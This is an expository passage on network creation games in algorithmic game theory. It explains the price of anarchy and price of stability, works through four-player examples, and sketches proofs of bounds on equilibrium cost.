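# Price of anarchy and price of stability in network creation games

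## The network creation game and the two ratios

A network creation game is a model of a network that grows without a central planner. Each node stands for an independent party, such as an Internet provider, that decides which links to build and pays for them. Building fewer links saves money but may leave a party farther from the others. Researchers in algorithmic game theory, which combines computer science with the study of strategic choice, use the model to measure the effect of having no planner. They calculate the ratio between the cost of the networks that self-interested parties settle on and the cost of the cheapest network a planner could have built for the same parties.

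The usual motivation is the Internet. Graham, Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *Anarchy Is Free in Network Creation*, describe it as the work of countless agents, many of whom built connections to suit their own objectives. Such a process can easily waste money. A link that would shorten many people's routes may never be built, because the one party able to pay for it gains too little.

### Where the ratios come from

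Before the network creation game was introduced, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance the Internet loses because its users and service providers act selfishly, with no authority to steer them towards a common goal such as minimizing total delay. They modelled the outcome of selfish behaviour as a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others. Earlier work had compared the best equilibrium with the optimum, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all.

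Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's smallest example has two parties, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. If each party tosses a coin to choose its link, neither can do better by favouring one link, since the other party is equally likely to be on either. Half of the time both choose the same link, which then carries a load of 2. Otherwise each link carries 1, so the expected maximum load is 3/2. A planner would assign one party to each link, for a maximum load of 1, so the ratio is 3/2. They proved that the ratio on two identical links never exceeds 3/2 for any number of parties. In 1999 they called this measure the coordination ratio. The journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), used the now standard name, the price of anarchy.

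The best equilibrium is also useful, because a protocol can propose it to users. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) considers a protocol that proposes a network to all users, each of whom can accept it or defect. The designer should propose the cheapest network that no user will want to leave. That network is the best Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability is its cost divided by the cost of the optimum.

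The two ratios can differ greatly. Suppose k users all want to connect the same two points. They can use a link of cost 1 or a link of cost k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to switch. With a hundred users, this equilibrium costs a hundred times the optimum, in which everyone shares the cheap link. The optimum is also an equilibrium. For games with this kind of cost sharing, Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium never costs more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the optimum, or about 5.2 times for a hundred users.

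In economics, Jackson and Wolinsky's *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996) models people who form and cut ties for their own benefit. In its connections model, a direct contact is worth δ to a player, a contact's contact is worth δ², and so on, with δ between 0 and 1. Each direct link needs the consent of both players and costs each of them c. When c is low, the network with the highest total value links every player to every other. When c is intermediate, it is a star, in which each player's only link is to one central player. When c is very high, it has no links.

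However, the network that is best for the group may not be stable. When c exceeds δ, the centre of a star is worse off for each link to an outer node and will cut it. Jackson and Wolinsky showed that in this range every stable network with any links has too many.

Their result establishes that stable and efficient networks can differ but does not quantify the gap, which the worst-equilibrium ratio measures. Fabrikant, Luthra, Maneva, Papadimitriou and Shenker combined the two lines of work in 2003 in a game where players buy links on their own and want short routes to everyone else. Kliemann (2012), in *The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model*, regards theirs as the first quantitative study of the price of anarchy in a game of this form. The model is extremely simple, and Dippel and Vetta (2023), in *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture*, credit it with inspiring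 a wide range of later models.

### The rules

The game has n players, one for each node. Player v chooses a set S(v) of other players and buys a link to each of them. The resulting network consists of all links bought by at least one of the two players they connect. Every link costs its buyer the same link price, α. The buyer owns the link and only they can remove it, but every player can use it in both directions for free.

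The distance d(v, w) is the number of links on a shortest route between v and w. Player v pays

cost(v) = α · |S(v)| + Σ d(v, w),

where |S(v)| is the number of links that v buys and the sum runs over all other players w. Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2012), in *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games*, call the two parts the creation cost and the usage cost. If no route leads from v to some other player, that distance is infinite, and so is v's cost. Demaine and colleagues also study a max game, in which the usage cost is the distance to the farthest player only; the version with the sum is the sum game.

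Link price and distance are in the same units, so a player will pay 5 for a link only if it shortens that player's routes by at least 5 steps in total. How large a saving that is per route depends on the number of players, n. Demaine and colleagues point out that dividing all costs by n turns the usage cost into an average distance. To be worth buying at α = 100, a link must bring its buyer about one step closer to everyone on average if there are 100 players, but only a hundredth of a step closer if there are 10,000.

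The social cost is the sum of what all players pay. If each link has one owner and the network has m links, it comes to

social cost = α · m + Σ d(v, w),

with the sum now over all ordered pairs, so that each pair of players counts twice, once from each end. The network with the lowest social cost is the social optimum.

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a choice of links by every player in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own links, even by dropping several and buying several new ones at once. Every equilibrium network is connected, because a player who cannot reach someone has infinite cost and could make it finite by buying a link to every other player. No link has two owners, because either owner could stop paying for it and the link would remain.

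Both ratios now have an exact meaning for given n and α:

- Price of anarchy = social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ social cost of the optimum.
- Price of stability = social cost of the best Nash equilibrium ÷ social cost of the optimum.

Both ratios are at least 1, and the price of stability is at most the price of anarchy. A price of stability of 1 means that some optimal network is also an equilibrium, which the definitions do not guarantee. A price of anarchy of 1 is a much stronger condition because it means that every equilibrium is optimal.

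### Shapes and growth rates

A few network shapes come up often. In a path the nodes form a line, and in a cycle they form a ring. A clique, or complete graph, has a link between every two nodes. A tree is a connected network without cycles. It always has n − 1 links, the fewest that can connect n nodes. Paths and stars are trees. The diameter of a network is the largest distance between any two of its nodes. It is 1 in a clique, 2 in a star with at least two outer nodes, and n − 1 in a path. A bridge is a link whose removal would disconnect the network, or equivalently a link that lies on no cycle. Every link in a tree is a bridge, so losing any one of them disconnects the tree.

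The usage cost depends heavily on the network's shape. With n = 100 players, a path and a star both have 99 links, so they cost the same to build. The distances summed over all ordered pairs are 2(n − 1)² = 19,602 in the star and n(n² − 1)/3 = 333,300 in the path, about 17 times as much.

Most theorems about the game describe growth of this kind and omit the constants. In Kliemann's simple form of the notation, "x = O(y)" means that x is at most some constant times y, "x = Ω(y)" that x is at least some constant times y, and "x = Θ(y)" that both hold, possibly with different constants. For example, the distances in a star add up to Θ(n²) and those in a path to Θ(n³). O(1) is a quantity that stays below a fixed number, and o(1) is one that tends to 0 as n grows, so a price of anarchy of 1 + o(1) approaches 1 in large networks.

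Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in their game is O(√α). At α = 10,000, this puts the worst equilibrium at no more than 100 times the optimum, multiplied by a constant that the notation omits. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that an equilibrium that bad exists.

### Four players and a link price of 2

With four players one can work everything out by hand. Take α = 2. Up to relabelling of the nodes there are six connected networks:

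| Network | Links | Creation cost | Usage cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 3 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Star | 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Cycle | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Triangle with a fourth node attached | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Clique with one link missing | 5 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Clique | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Five of the six cost the same, for a simple reason. All five have a diameter of at most 2, so two players without a direct link are exactly two steps apart. A new link between them costs 2 and shortens the distance by one step for each of them, which saves 2. Only the path has a pair at distance 3, and it is the only one that costs more. The optimum is therefore 24. (The tie is peculiar to this link price: for any number of players, the clique is optimal below α = 2 and the star from 2 upwards.)

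To check whether the path is an equilibrium, we label its nodes A, B, C and D in order and assume that B buys the links to A and C, and C buys the link to D. Each player has eight possible sets of links, the current one and seven alternatives. The next table lists every alternative that leaves the player able to reach everyone.

| Player | Buys now | Pays now | Alternatives, with the cost of each |
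|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0 + 6 = 6 | B: 8; C: 6; D: 6; B and C: 8; B and D: 8; C and D: 7; all three: 9 |
| B | A and C | 4 + 4 = 8 | A and D: 8; all three: 9 |
| C | D | 2 + 4 = 6 | A and D: 7; B and D: 8; all three: 9 |
| D | nothing | 0 + 6 = 6 | A: 6; B: 6; C: 8; A and B: 7; A and C: 8; B and C: 8; all three: 9 |

A is 1, 2 and 3 steps from B, C and D, so its cost is 6. A link to C would bring C and D one step closer each, and a link to D would bring D two steps closer. Either link would reduce A's total distance by 2 but cost 2 to build, leaving A's cost unchanged. A second link to B would add 2 to A's cost without shortening any distance. The same holds for D by symmetry.

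B and C have fewer options. If B dropped its link to A, A would be cut off and B's cost would be infinite. The same is true of C and its link to D. B must also keep a link to the far side, but its cost is the same whether that link leads to C or to D. For both B and C, buying more links would cost more than it saves.

No player can lower their cost by changing their choice, so the path is a Nash equilibrium. It also has the highest total cost of the six networks, so it is the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 26/24 = 13/12, meaning the worst equilibrium costs about 8 percent more than the optimum.

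The price of stability is 1, because the star whose centre owns all three links is an equilibrium with the minimum total cost, 24. The centre has a cost of 6 for links and 3 for distances, a total of 9, and dropping any link would disconnect a player. Each outer node owns no links and has a distance cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Adding a link to another outer node would cost it 2 and reduce its distance cost by only 1.

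Whether the path is an equilibrium depends on who owns each link. If A rather than B owns the link between them, and nothing else changes, A's cost is 2 + 6 = 8. If A replaces that link with one to C, it is one step from C and two steps from B and D, so its cost falls to 2 + 5 = 7. The path is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and A's move turns it into a star with C at the centre. When B owned the link, A could not make this exchange because it had no link to give up and could only add one at an extra cost of 2.

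The bad equilibrium also depends on the link price. At α = 1.9, player A would buy the link to C, since paying 1.9 to reduce her total distance from 6 to 4 lowers her cost, and the path would no longer be an equilibrium. Above α = 2 the path remains an equilibrium, but the ratio shrinks as α grows, because the path and the star have the same creation cost and it makes up more of the total. The ratio is 29/27 at α = 3 and 50/48 at α = 10.

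### When a model counts welfare

In Jackson and Wolinsky's model, players have utilities, which are benefits minus costs, and the goal is to maximize their sum, the social welfare. The worst equilibrium is then the one with the lowest welfare. Many authors invert the ratio and divide the optimal welfare by that of the worst equilibrium, so that 1 is still the best value and larger numbers are still worse. Others keep the equilibrium in the numerator and get a number between 0 and 1. A price of anarchy of 2 under the first convention is 1/2 under the second.

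Even for the same networks, a ratio of welfare can differ from a ratio of costs. Suppose that each of the four players above also receives a benefit of 7, regardless of the network. This does not affect anyone's choices, so the equilibria stay the same. But the welfare of the optimum is 28 − 24 = 4 and that of the path is 28 − 26 = 2, so the price of anarchy is 2 instead of 13/12. With a benefit of 6.5 each, the welfare of the path is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Bounds should not be compared without checking whether each is a ratio of costs or of welfare.

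### The steps of an evaluation

To apply the ratios to a network, one first specifies who may build a link, whose consent it takes, who pays for it, and what a player loses by being far from the others or cut off from them. Small differences in the rules can decide whether a network is stable, as the ownership of one link in the path shows.

The next step is to find the optimum and then the equilibria. For four players, a table is enough. With 30 players, each has 2²⁹ possible sets of links, more than 500 million, so even checking whether a single network is an equilibrium by listing them takes heavy computation. Researchers therefore rarely list equilibria for large n. Instead, they show that if distances in a network are too long, some player would gain by buying a particular link, so the network is not an equilibrium. This limits how much an equilibrium can cost and so gives an upper bound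 on the price of anarchy, which may be well above the true value.

The assumptions behind this analysis are demanding. Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the players actually reach an equilibrium. Kliemann calls the ratio a static measure, one that assumes equilibrium networks emerge and does not track how a network changes over time. The basic game also assumes that every link has the same price and that every player is equally interested in reaching every other. Neither assumption fits an Internet provider that sends most of its traffic to three neighbours and pays far more for a cable across an ocean than for one across a street.

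## Finding the cheapest network and the cheapest equilibrium

Both ratios divide by the cost of the social optimum, so evaluating them starts with finding that optimum. If relabelled copies count only once, the four-player game had only six connected networks to compare, but a ten-player game has more than 11 million. A short counting argument covers them all at once.

### The cheapest network

A network with n players has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of players. Each of its m links puts two of these pairs at distance 1, one in each direction. Every other pair is at distance 2 or more. Lin (2021), in *Network Creation Games*, adds this up as follows:

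social cost ≥ α · m + 2m + 2(n(n − 1) − 2m) = 2n(n − 1) + (α − 2) · m.

The two sides are equal exactly when the diameter is at most 2, because then no pair is farther apart than the count assumes.

Only the last term depends on the number of links. When α is below 2, that term is negative, and the bound is lowest for the clique, which has the most links. When α is above 2, the bound is lowest for trees, which have the fewest links, n − 1. The clique has a diameter of 1 and the star a diameter of 2, so the cost of each equals the bound and each is optimal in its range. The star is the only tree with a diameter of at most 2, so no other network has as low a cost when α is above 2. When α is exactly 2, the last term is zero and every network with a diameter of at most 2 is optimal, as in the four-player table.

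The star costs (n − 1)(2n − 2 + α) and the clique costs n(n − 1)(1 + α/2). With ten players and α = 5, the star's 9 links cost 45 and its distances add 162, for a total of 207. The clique's 45 links cost 225 and its distances add 90, for a total of 315, about 52 percent more than the star. At α = 1 the clique is cheaper, with a total of 135 compared with 171 for the star.

The same threshold, α = 2, appears in *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (2026), which studies a game whose links are open only at certain times. The optimum has as many links as possible when α < 2, and as few as the timing and a diameter of 2 permit when α ≥ 2.

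### When the optimum is also an equilibrium

A player who drops a link from the clique saves α but ends up one step farther from one other player. The clique is therefore an equilibrium when α ≤ 1. When α < 1, it is the only equilibrium, since either of two unlinked players would gain by buying the missing link. When α > 1, the clique is not an equilibrium, since any player who owns a link would gain by dropping it.

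Graham and colleagues note that the star is an equilibrium from α = 1 upwards. As with four players, an extra link between two outer players saves its buyer only 1. Unlike the four-player path, the star stays an equilibrium whoever owns the links. With ten players and α = 5, a centre that owns every link pays 54 and the others pay 17 each. If the outer players own the links, the centre pays 9 and the others pay 22 each. The total cost is 207 either way, so a planner who proposes the star can also choose who pays for the links.

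The price of stability is therefore 1 when α ≤ 1, because the clique is both optimal and an equilibrium, and when α ≥ 2, because the star is both.

Between 1 and 2 the interests of the group and of the buyer diverge. A link between two players who are two steps apart saves each of them one step, so the group gains whenever the link costs less than 2. The buyer counts only its own step and will not pay more than 1. The clique is then the only optimum but is not an equilibrium. The star still is, and its cost relative to the clique is

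star ÷ clique = (2n − 2 + α) / (n(1 + α/2)) = 4/(2 + α) − (4 − 2α)/(n(2 + α)).

The subtracted term is positive when α is below 2, so the ratio is less than 4/(2 + α), which is less than 4/3 when α is above 1. Just above α = 1, the ratio is about 1.27 for ten players and 1.33 for a hundred. At α = 1.5, it is 1.11 for ten players.

The price of stability is at most this ratio and may be lower, because the star is the worst equilibrium in this range. Every equilibrium has a diameter of at most 2, since a player three steps from another would gain by adding a link that costs less than 2 and saves at least 2. Among networks of diameter at most 2, the star has the fewest links, and below α = 2 fewer links mean a higher total cost.

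Four players at α = 1.5 illustrate the difference. In a cycle where each player owns one link, everyone pays 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, and no player can pay less by choosing any of the seven other sets of links available to them. The cycle costs 22 in total, the star 22.5 and the clique 21. In each of the other two networks of diameter 2, some player would gain by dropping a link. The price of stability is therefore 22/21, or about 1.05, and the price of anarchy is 22.5/21, or about 1.07.

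For α ≥ 2, the basic game always has a socially optimal equilibrium, so any loss of efficiency comes from players ending up in a different one.

### A game whose only equilibrium is expensive

Other network games have no good equilibrium to propose. In the fair cost-sharing game of Anshelevich and colleagues, each of k players chooses a route between two given points, using any links in the network. The players who use a link split its price equally, and they pay nothing for distance.

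In their example, all players start at the same source and each has its own destination. Player 1 has a private route priced 1, player 2 has one priced 1/2, player 3 has one priced 1/3, and so on. All of them can also use a shared route that costs slightly more than 1, say 1.01. The cheapest solution puts everybody on the shared route. With four players, it unravels like this:

| Players on the shared route | Share each pays | Who leaves, and for what price | Total cost afterwards |
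|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.253 | Player 4, for 0.250 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.337 | Player 3, for 0.333 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.505 | Player 2, for 0.500 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 1.010 | Player 1, for 1.000 | 2.08 |

Player 4 saves 0.0025 by leaving the shared route and adds about 0.25 to the total the other three pay. Once everyone has left, nobody returns, because a lone user of the shared route would pay 1.01. This is the only equilibrium, because whenever j players use the shared route, at least one of them has a private route that costs 1/j or less, which is below the 1.01/j share.

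The only equilibrium therefore costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, while the optimum costs 1.01. As the price of the shared route approaches 1, the ratio of these costs approaches 2.08. For k players, the ratio approaches the harmonic number H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of k and is about 7.5 for a thousand players.

Such losses can also arise without cost sharing. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) concerns players who send packets through a network whose links process them in order of arrival. It presents a sequence of games in which the ratio of even the best equilibrium's cost to the optimum approaches at least e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

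### Why the loss stops at the harmonic number

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that no fair cost-sharing game does worse than this example. Their proof uses a potential function, which assigns a single number to the whole network. When a player changes its route, that number changes by the same amount as the player's cost. Robert Rosenthal had introduced the method to show that a wide class of games has equilibria.

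A link of price c with x users contributes c · H(x) = c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x) to the potential. If one of those users leaves, the contribution falls by c/x, the share that user was paying. If another user joins instead, it rises by c/(x + 1), the share the new user will pay. When a player changes route, the potential therefore changes by the same amount as that player's own cost, regardless of the effect on other players.

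The proof then takes three steps.

1. Start from the optimum and let players switch routes one at a time, each only if it saves money. Every switch lowers the potential. There are finitely many combinations of routes, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.
2. A link in use contributes at least its price c to the potential and at most c · H(k). The potential of any network therefore lies between its total cost and H(k) times its total cost.
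3. The potential at the start is thus at most H(k) times the cost of the optimum. It has not risen since, and the equilibrium costs no more than its potential. So the equilibrium costs at most H(k) times the optimum.

In the four-player example, the players' moves reduce the potential, which none of them cares about, from 2.104 to 2.083, while the total cost roughly doubles from 1.01 to 2.083.

The same argument works under several other rules. The bound is unchanged if a link's price rises more and more slowly as users are added, as with bulk discounts. It is also unchanged if each player also pays for the length of its own route, which makes the game more like network creation. If links slow down in proportion to their traffic and players pay for the delay, the bound doubles to 2H(k).

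The argument fails when players pay in proportion to their traffic instead of equally. Anshelevich and colleagues constructed such games in which the price of stability grows in proportion to k. Chen and Roughgarden's *Network Design with Weighted Players* (2006) shows that such a game may have no equilibrium in which every player settles on one route, which leaves no best equilibrium to compare with the optimum.

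### Links that work in both directions

The harmonic number is the exact bound for networks of one-way links. In Anshelevich and colleagues' example, the shared route ends at a junction with a free link to each destination. If those free links worked both ways, the expensive equilibrium would no longer exist, because all four players could take player 4's private route for a total of 1/4 and reach the other destinations through the junction.

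Two-way networks can still have a price of stability above 1. Suppose two players want to reach the same source. Each can use a direct link that costs 2, and a link between the players costs 1.01. The cheapest solution is one direct link plus the connecting link, for a total of 3.01. But the player without a direct link would pay 1.01 plus half of 2, or 2.01, so it prefers to buy its own for 2. The best equilibrium therefore uses both direct links and costs 4. The ratio approaches 4/3 as the price of the connecting link approaches 1. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability for two players with a common source is at most 4/3.

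For larger numbers of players, the answer is still open. Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, lowered the upper bound for n players from H(n) to just over H(n/2) when n is large. They compared the equilibrium with the lowest potential with n alternatives, in each of which everyone detours along one player's equilibrium route where possible. This lowers the bound by only about 0.69 (ln 2), so it still grows with n. The worst example they report has a price of stability of about 2.25. As of 2026, their bound appears to be the best general one, and nobody has established whether the true value grows with n.

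Evidence from special cases favours a constant:

- Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli (2020), in *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design*, proved that the price of stability is constant when every node is a player who wants to reach the same source.
- Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, allowed nodes without a player. They obtained a constant as long as no link joins two such nodes.
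- *Improved bounds on the price of stability in network cost sharing* replaces Nash equilibrium with a looser notion of stability and proves a constant for games with a common destination. The looser notion covers all the equilibria in the bad examples found until then, so those techniques could not have produced a ratio that grows without limit.

The looser notion allows more networks than Nash equilibrium does, and its best network may be cheaper than the best Nash equilibrium, so the constant does not automatically carry over.

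### Choosing between the two ratios

The choice between the price of anarchy and the price of stability depends on whether someone can propose a network to all players at once. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that a protocol does this in most networking applications, and that the price of anarchy suits situations with essentially no protocol between the players. Mamageishvili and colleagues likewise consider a central authority that can make suggestions but cannot force players to follow them.

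A small example in *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (2026) shows how much depends on that authority. Two agents start at each corner of a triangle, one headed to each of the other corners, and an agent incurs a cost when it meets another coming the opposite way on a link. If all six take the direct route, two agents meet on every side and each incurs a cost of 1. An agent who switched to the longer route would meet more agents, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 6. If everyone travels round the triangle in the same direction, nobody meets and the cost is 0, so a rule that traffic goes clockwise would remove the entire loss. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is unbounded.

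The authority can propose a good equilibrium only if it can find one. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fair cost-sharing game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. If players start from the optimum and improve their routes one at a time, they reach an equilibrium within the H(k) limit, but Anshelevich and colleagues also showed that this process can take a number of steps exponential in the number of players.

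Players already in a bad equilibrium gain nothing by leaving it one at a time, so an announcement helps the hundred users stuck on the expensive link in the earlier example only if enough of them expect others to follow it. An announcement made before anything is built avoids this problem.

In the basic network creation game with a link price of 2 or more, finding the best equilibrium is trivial because it is a star. An operator could propose a star, and no single player would gain by changing its links. Internet providers negotiate their own connections without such an operator, so the relevant figure for them is the cost of the worst equilibrium.

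## Proving a limit on the cost of the worst equilibrium

For α ≥ 2, the denominator of the price of anarchy is the cost of the star. The numerator is the cost of the worst equilibrium, and large networks have far too many equilibria to list. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that even finding one player's best choice is NP-hard. The lecture slides *Local Connection Game* (2024) show why with a link price between 1 and 2, where a newcomer to an existing network does best to link to the smallest set of nodes such that every node outside the set has a neighbour in it. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a set in every network.

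In an equilibrium, no player can lower their cost by changing only their own strategy. A proof can therefore start from the inequality for any change that is easy to analyse, such as buying a single link, without finding the player's best change.

### Shortcuts limit the diameter

Suppose players u and v are d steps apart in an equilibrium, and u considers buying a direct link to v. The link would bring v closer by d − 1 steps. The node just before v on the old route was d − 1 steps away and would now be 2 steps away, a saving of d − 3. For the node before that, the saving is d − 5, and so on until about halfway along the route. For d = 6 the savings are 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. In general they add up to ⌊d²/4⌋, which is d²/4 rounded down to a whole number.

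Since u has not bought the link, the saving cannot exceed the price:

⌊d²/4⌋ ≤ α, and therefore d ≤ √(4α + 1).

The diameter of an equilibrium is thus at most about 2√α. At α = 100 it is at most 20, because a link between two players 21 steps apart would save its buyer at least 110, which is more than α. Likewise, the four-player path is not an equilibrium when α is below 2, because a link between its ends would save its buyer 2.

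Mantis (2014), in *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game*, counts only the saving on the distance to v, rather than the savings along the whole route. This gives a simpler but much looser limit of d − 1 ≤ α, which allows a diameter of up to 101 at α = 100.

The argument assumes that u can buy the link without anyone's consent and wants to be close to the nodes on the path to v. If u cared only about its distance to v, the argument would give only the weaker limit of α + 1. Even that limit fails in the max game, because another node may be as far from u as v is, and a link to v might not bring that node closer.

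### From the diameter to the cost

If a network has diameter d, its usage cost is at most d times that of the optimum, because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs is at most d steps apart in that network and at least 1 step apart in any network.

Bounding the creation cost needs a separate argument, because a network with short distances may have far too many links. With 1,000 players and α = 100, a clique has a diameter of 1 but costs 24 times as much as a star. The clique is not an equilibrium, because its players would drop links. The next step of the proof uses this deviation.

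*Local Connection Game* compares each link's cost with the distance it saves. Suppose u owns a link to v that is not a bridge. Dropping it would increase u's distance only to the players "behind" the link, those whom u reaches by a route that starts with it. Because the link is not a bridge, some other link connects the players behind it to the rest of the network. So u could still reach v by taking at most d steps to that other link, crossing it, and taking at most d more steps. The trip takes at most 2d + 1 steps instead of 1, so u's distance to each player behind the link grows by at most 2d.

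If b players are behind one of u's links that is not a bridge, dropping the link saves u α and adds at most 2d · b to u's usage cost. In an equilibrium, dropping the link cannot lower u's total cost, so α ≤ 2d · b. No player is behind two of u's links, so the values of b for these links sum to at most n − 1. Player u therefore spends at most 2d(n − 1) on links that are not bridges, and all n players together spend at most 2d · n(n − 1), which is at most 2d times the optimum's usage cost.

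This calculation does not cover bridges. Removing a bridge disconnects players and makes u's cost infinite, so u's choice to keep it does not limit the number of bridges. But a network has at most n − 1 bridges, and the optimum needs at least n − 1 links to connect everyone, so the bridges cost no more than the optimum's links. Adding the three parts gives a total of at most 3d times the optimum.

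Albers, Eilts and colleagues, in *On Nash equilibria for a network creation game*, used a different deviation that reduces this factor to d + 1. Lin sketches the proof. Choose any player r and mark one shortest route from r to each other player, so that the marked links form a tree. Every other player v then considers keeping the marked links it owns, dropping all its other links and buying one link to r. The tree stays intact, so v can reach everybody through r with at most one step more than r needs. In an equilibrium v pays no more than this alternative would cost:

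cost(v) ≤ α · (marked links that v owns + 1) + D(r) + (n − 1),

where D(r) is the sum of r's distances to all others. Player r itself pays at most the price of its marked links plus D(r). When we add up all players, each of the n − 1 marked links counts once, and each player except r adds one more link:

social cost ≤ 2α(n − 1) + n · D(r) + (n − 1)².

Since nobody is more than d steps from r, D(r) is at most d(n − 1), and the right-hand side is less than 2α(n − 1) + (d + 1) · n(n − 1). The optimum costs at least α(n − 1) + n(n − 1). The link term in the first sum is twice the one in the second, and the other term is d + 1 times as large, so the price of anarchy is at most d + 1. The proof also covers bridges, which are all marked links because no route from r can avoid them.

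Demaine and colleagues use the result for α ≥ 2, since the price of anarchy at lower link prices was already known. Its d only has to be at least as large as every distance from r, so r can be the most central player. In a path with an odd number of nodes, for example, the middle node is half the diameter away from each end.

Together with the limit on the diameter, this proves that the price of anarchy is at most √(4α + 1) + 1, which is the O(√α) bound of Fabrikant and colleagues with an explicit constant. The worst equilibrium therefore costs at most about 21 times the optimum at α = 100, and about 201 times at α = 10,000.

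The proof of the d + 1 bound requires that a player can drop several links and buy another in a single move, so it fails under rules that permit only one change at a time. The argument with bridges still works under those rules because u's only change is to drop one link. Later work on networks with failing links also uses the diameter to bound the cost.

### Why trees cost less than five times the star

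The limit of √(4α + 1) + 1 keeps rising with the link price, although very expensive links actually make equilibria simpler. If a player drops a link that is not a bridge, the network stays connected, and that player's distances add up to at most 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2. At any higher link price, dropping the link would pay. Every link in an equilibrium is then a bridge, so the network is a tree. (Much lower prices also rule out cycles, as the next section explains.)

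Fabrikant and colleagues proved that a tree equilibrium costs less than five times the optimum. The constant follows from the position of one central node. Every tree has a centroid, a node whose removal leaves no branch with more than n/2 nodes. Suppose a player v is D steps from the centroid and considers linking to it. At least n/2 nodes are outside v's branch, and v's route to each of them passes through the centroid, so the link would bring each of them D − 1 steps closer. Because v has not bought it,

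(D − 1) · n/2 ≤ α, and therefore D ≤ 1 + 2α/n.

Any two players are at most 2D steps apart, or 2 + 4α/n. The distances over all ordered pairs therefore add up to at most 2n(n − 1) + 4α(n − 1), and the tree's n − 1 links cost α(n − 1). After division by the cost of the star, the ratio is at most

(5α + 2n) / (α + 2n − 2),

which is always below 5. One α comes from the links and the other four from the distances.

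Bilò and Lenzner (2017), in *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game*, improved the limit to 3 + 2n/(2n + α) by looking at who owns the links. In a tree equilibrium, every link that does not touch the centroid belongs to the player at the end nearer the centroid. Each of these links leads to the centroid of the branch beyond it, since its owner would otherwise gain by moving it there. Each step outwards therefore at least halves the number of players in the remaining branch. On a long route, nearly all players are close to the inner end, so an outer player who bought a link to that end would come closer to almost all n players instead of only half of them. This reduces the limit on D from 1 + 2α/n to 4 + α/n.

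For trees with 100 players, the three limits on the ratio are:

| Link price α | From the diameter alone | From the centroid | Bilò and Lenzner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 2.35 | 3.67 |
| 400 | 41 | 3.68 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 4.34 | 3.17 |

The newer limit is lower only when α is above about 3n, because its extra steps matter less on longer routes. There is little room for improvement when α is high. Mantis reports that Fabrikant and colleagues also found equilibria whose cost comes arbitrarily close to three times the optimum, so no constant limit below 3 can hold for the whole game.

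The centroid argument can fail if the network has a cycle. If v has a path that avoids the centre, a link to the centre may shorten its routes to the other half of the network by far less than D − 1 steps. The number of links is also no longer fixed at n − 1.

### Neighbourhoods that have to grow

The √α argument also applies to networks with cycles, but it counts only the players along one route. In a large network, a new link usually shortens the routes to many other players too. To account for them, Demaine and colleagues count the players within k steps of a given player, including that player. They show that in an equilibrium this number must grow quickly with k. Since it can't exceed n, a fairly small k is enough to include everyone.

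The proof starts with k = 2 and shows that every player u has more than n/(2α) players within two steps. This is clear if more than half of the network is that close. Otherwise at least half is farther away, and the shortest route from u to each distant player passes through a node exactly two steps from u. At equilibrium, at most α players, counting w itself, can share such a node w, because otherwise u would gain by linking to w and saving at least one step to each of them. There must therefore be more than n/(2α) of these nodes.

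This is already enough when α is below √(n/2). Suppose that v is six or more steps from u. If v linked to u, everyone within two steps of u would be at most 3 steps from v instead of at least 4. More than n/(2α) players would become closer to v, which is more than α players, so v would gain by buying the link. Therefore nobody is more than five steps from u, and the price of anarchy is at most 6. At α = 100, this requires more than 20,000 players and lowers the limit on the price of anarchy from 21 to 6.

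With more than two million players at the same link price, the limit is 4. Some player then has at least α neighbours, and anyone four or more steps from that player would gain by linking to them.

For higher link prices, Demaine and colleagues repeat the counting in rounds. Suppose every player has more than s players within k steps. Let u be a player with at least half of the network more than 2k + 3 steps away, and call the players exactly 2k + 3 steps from u the ring. Choose centres on the ring one at a time, each more than 2k steps from those already chosen, until every player on the ring is within 2k steps of a centre.

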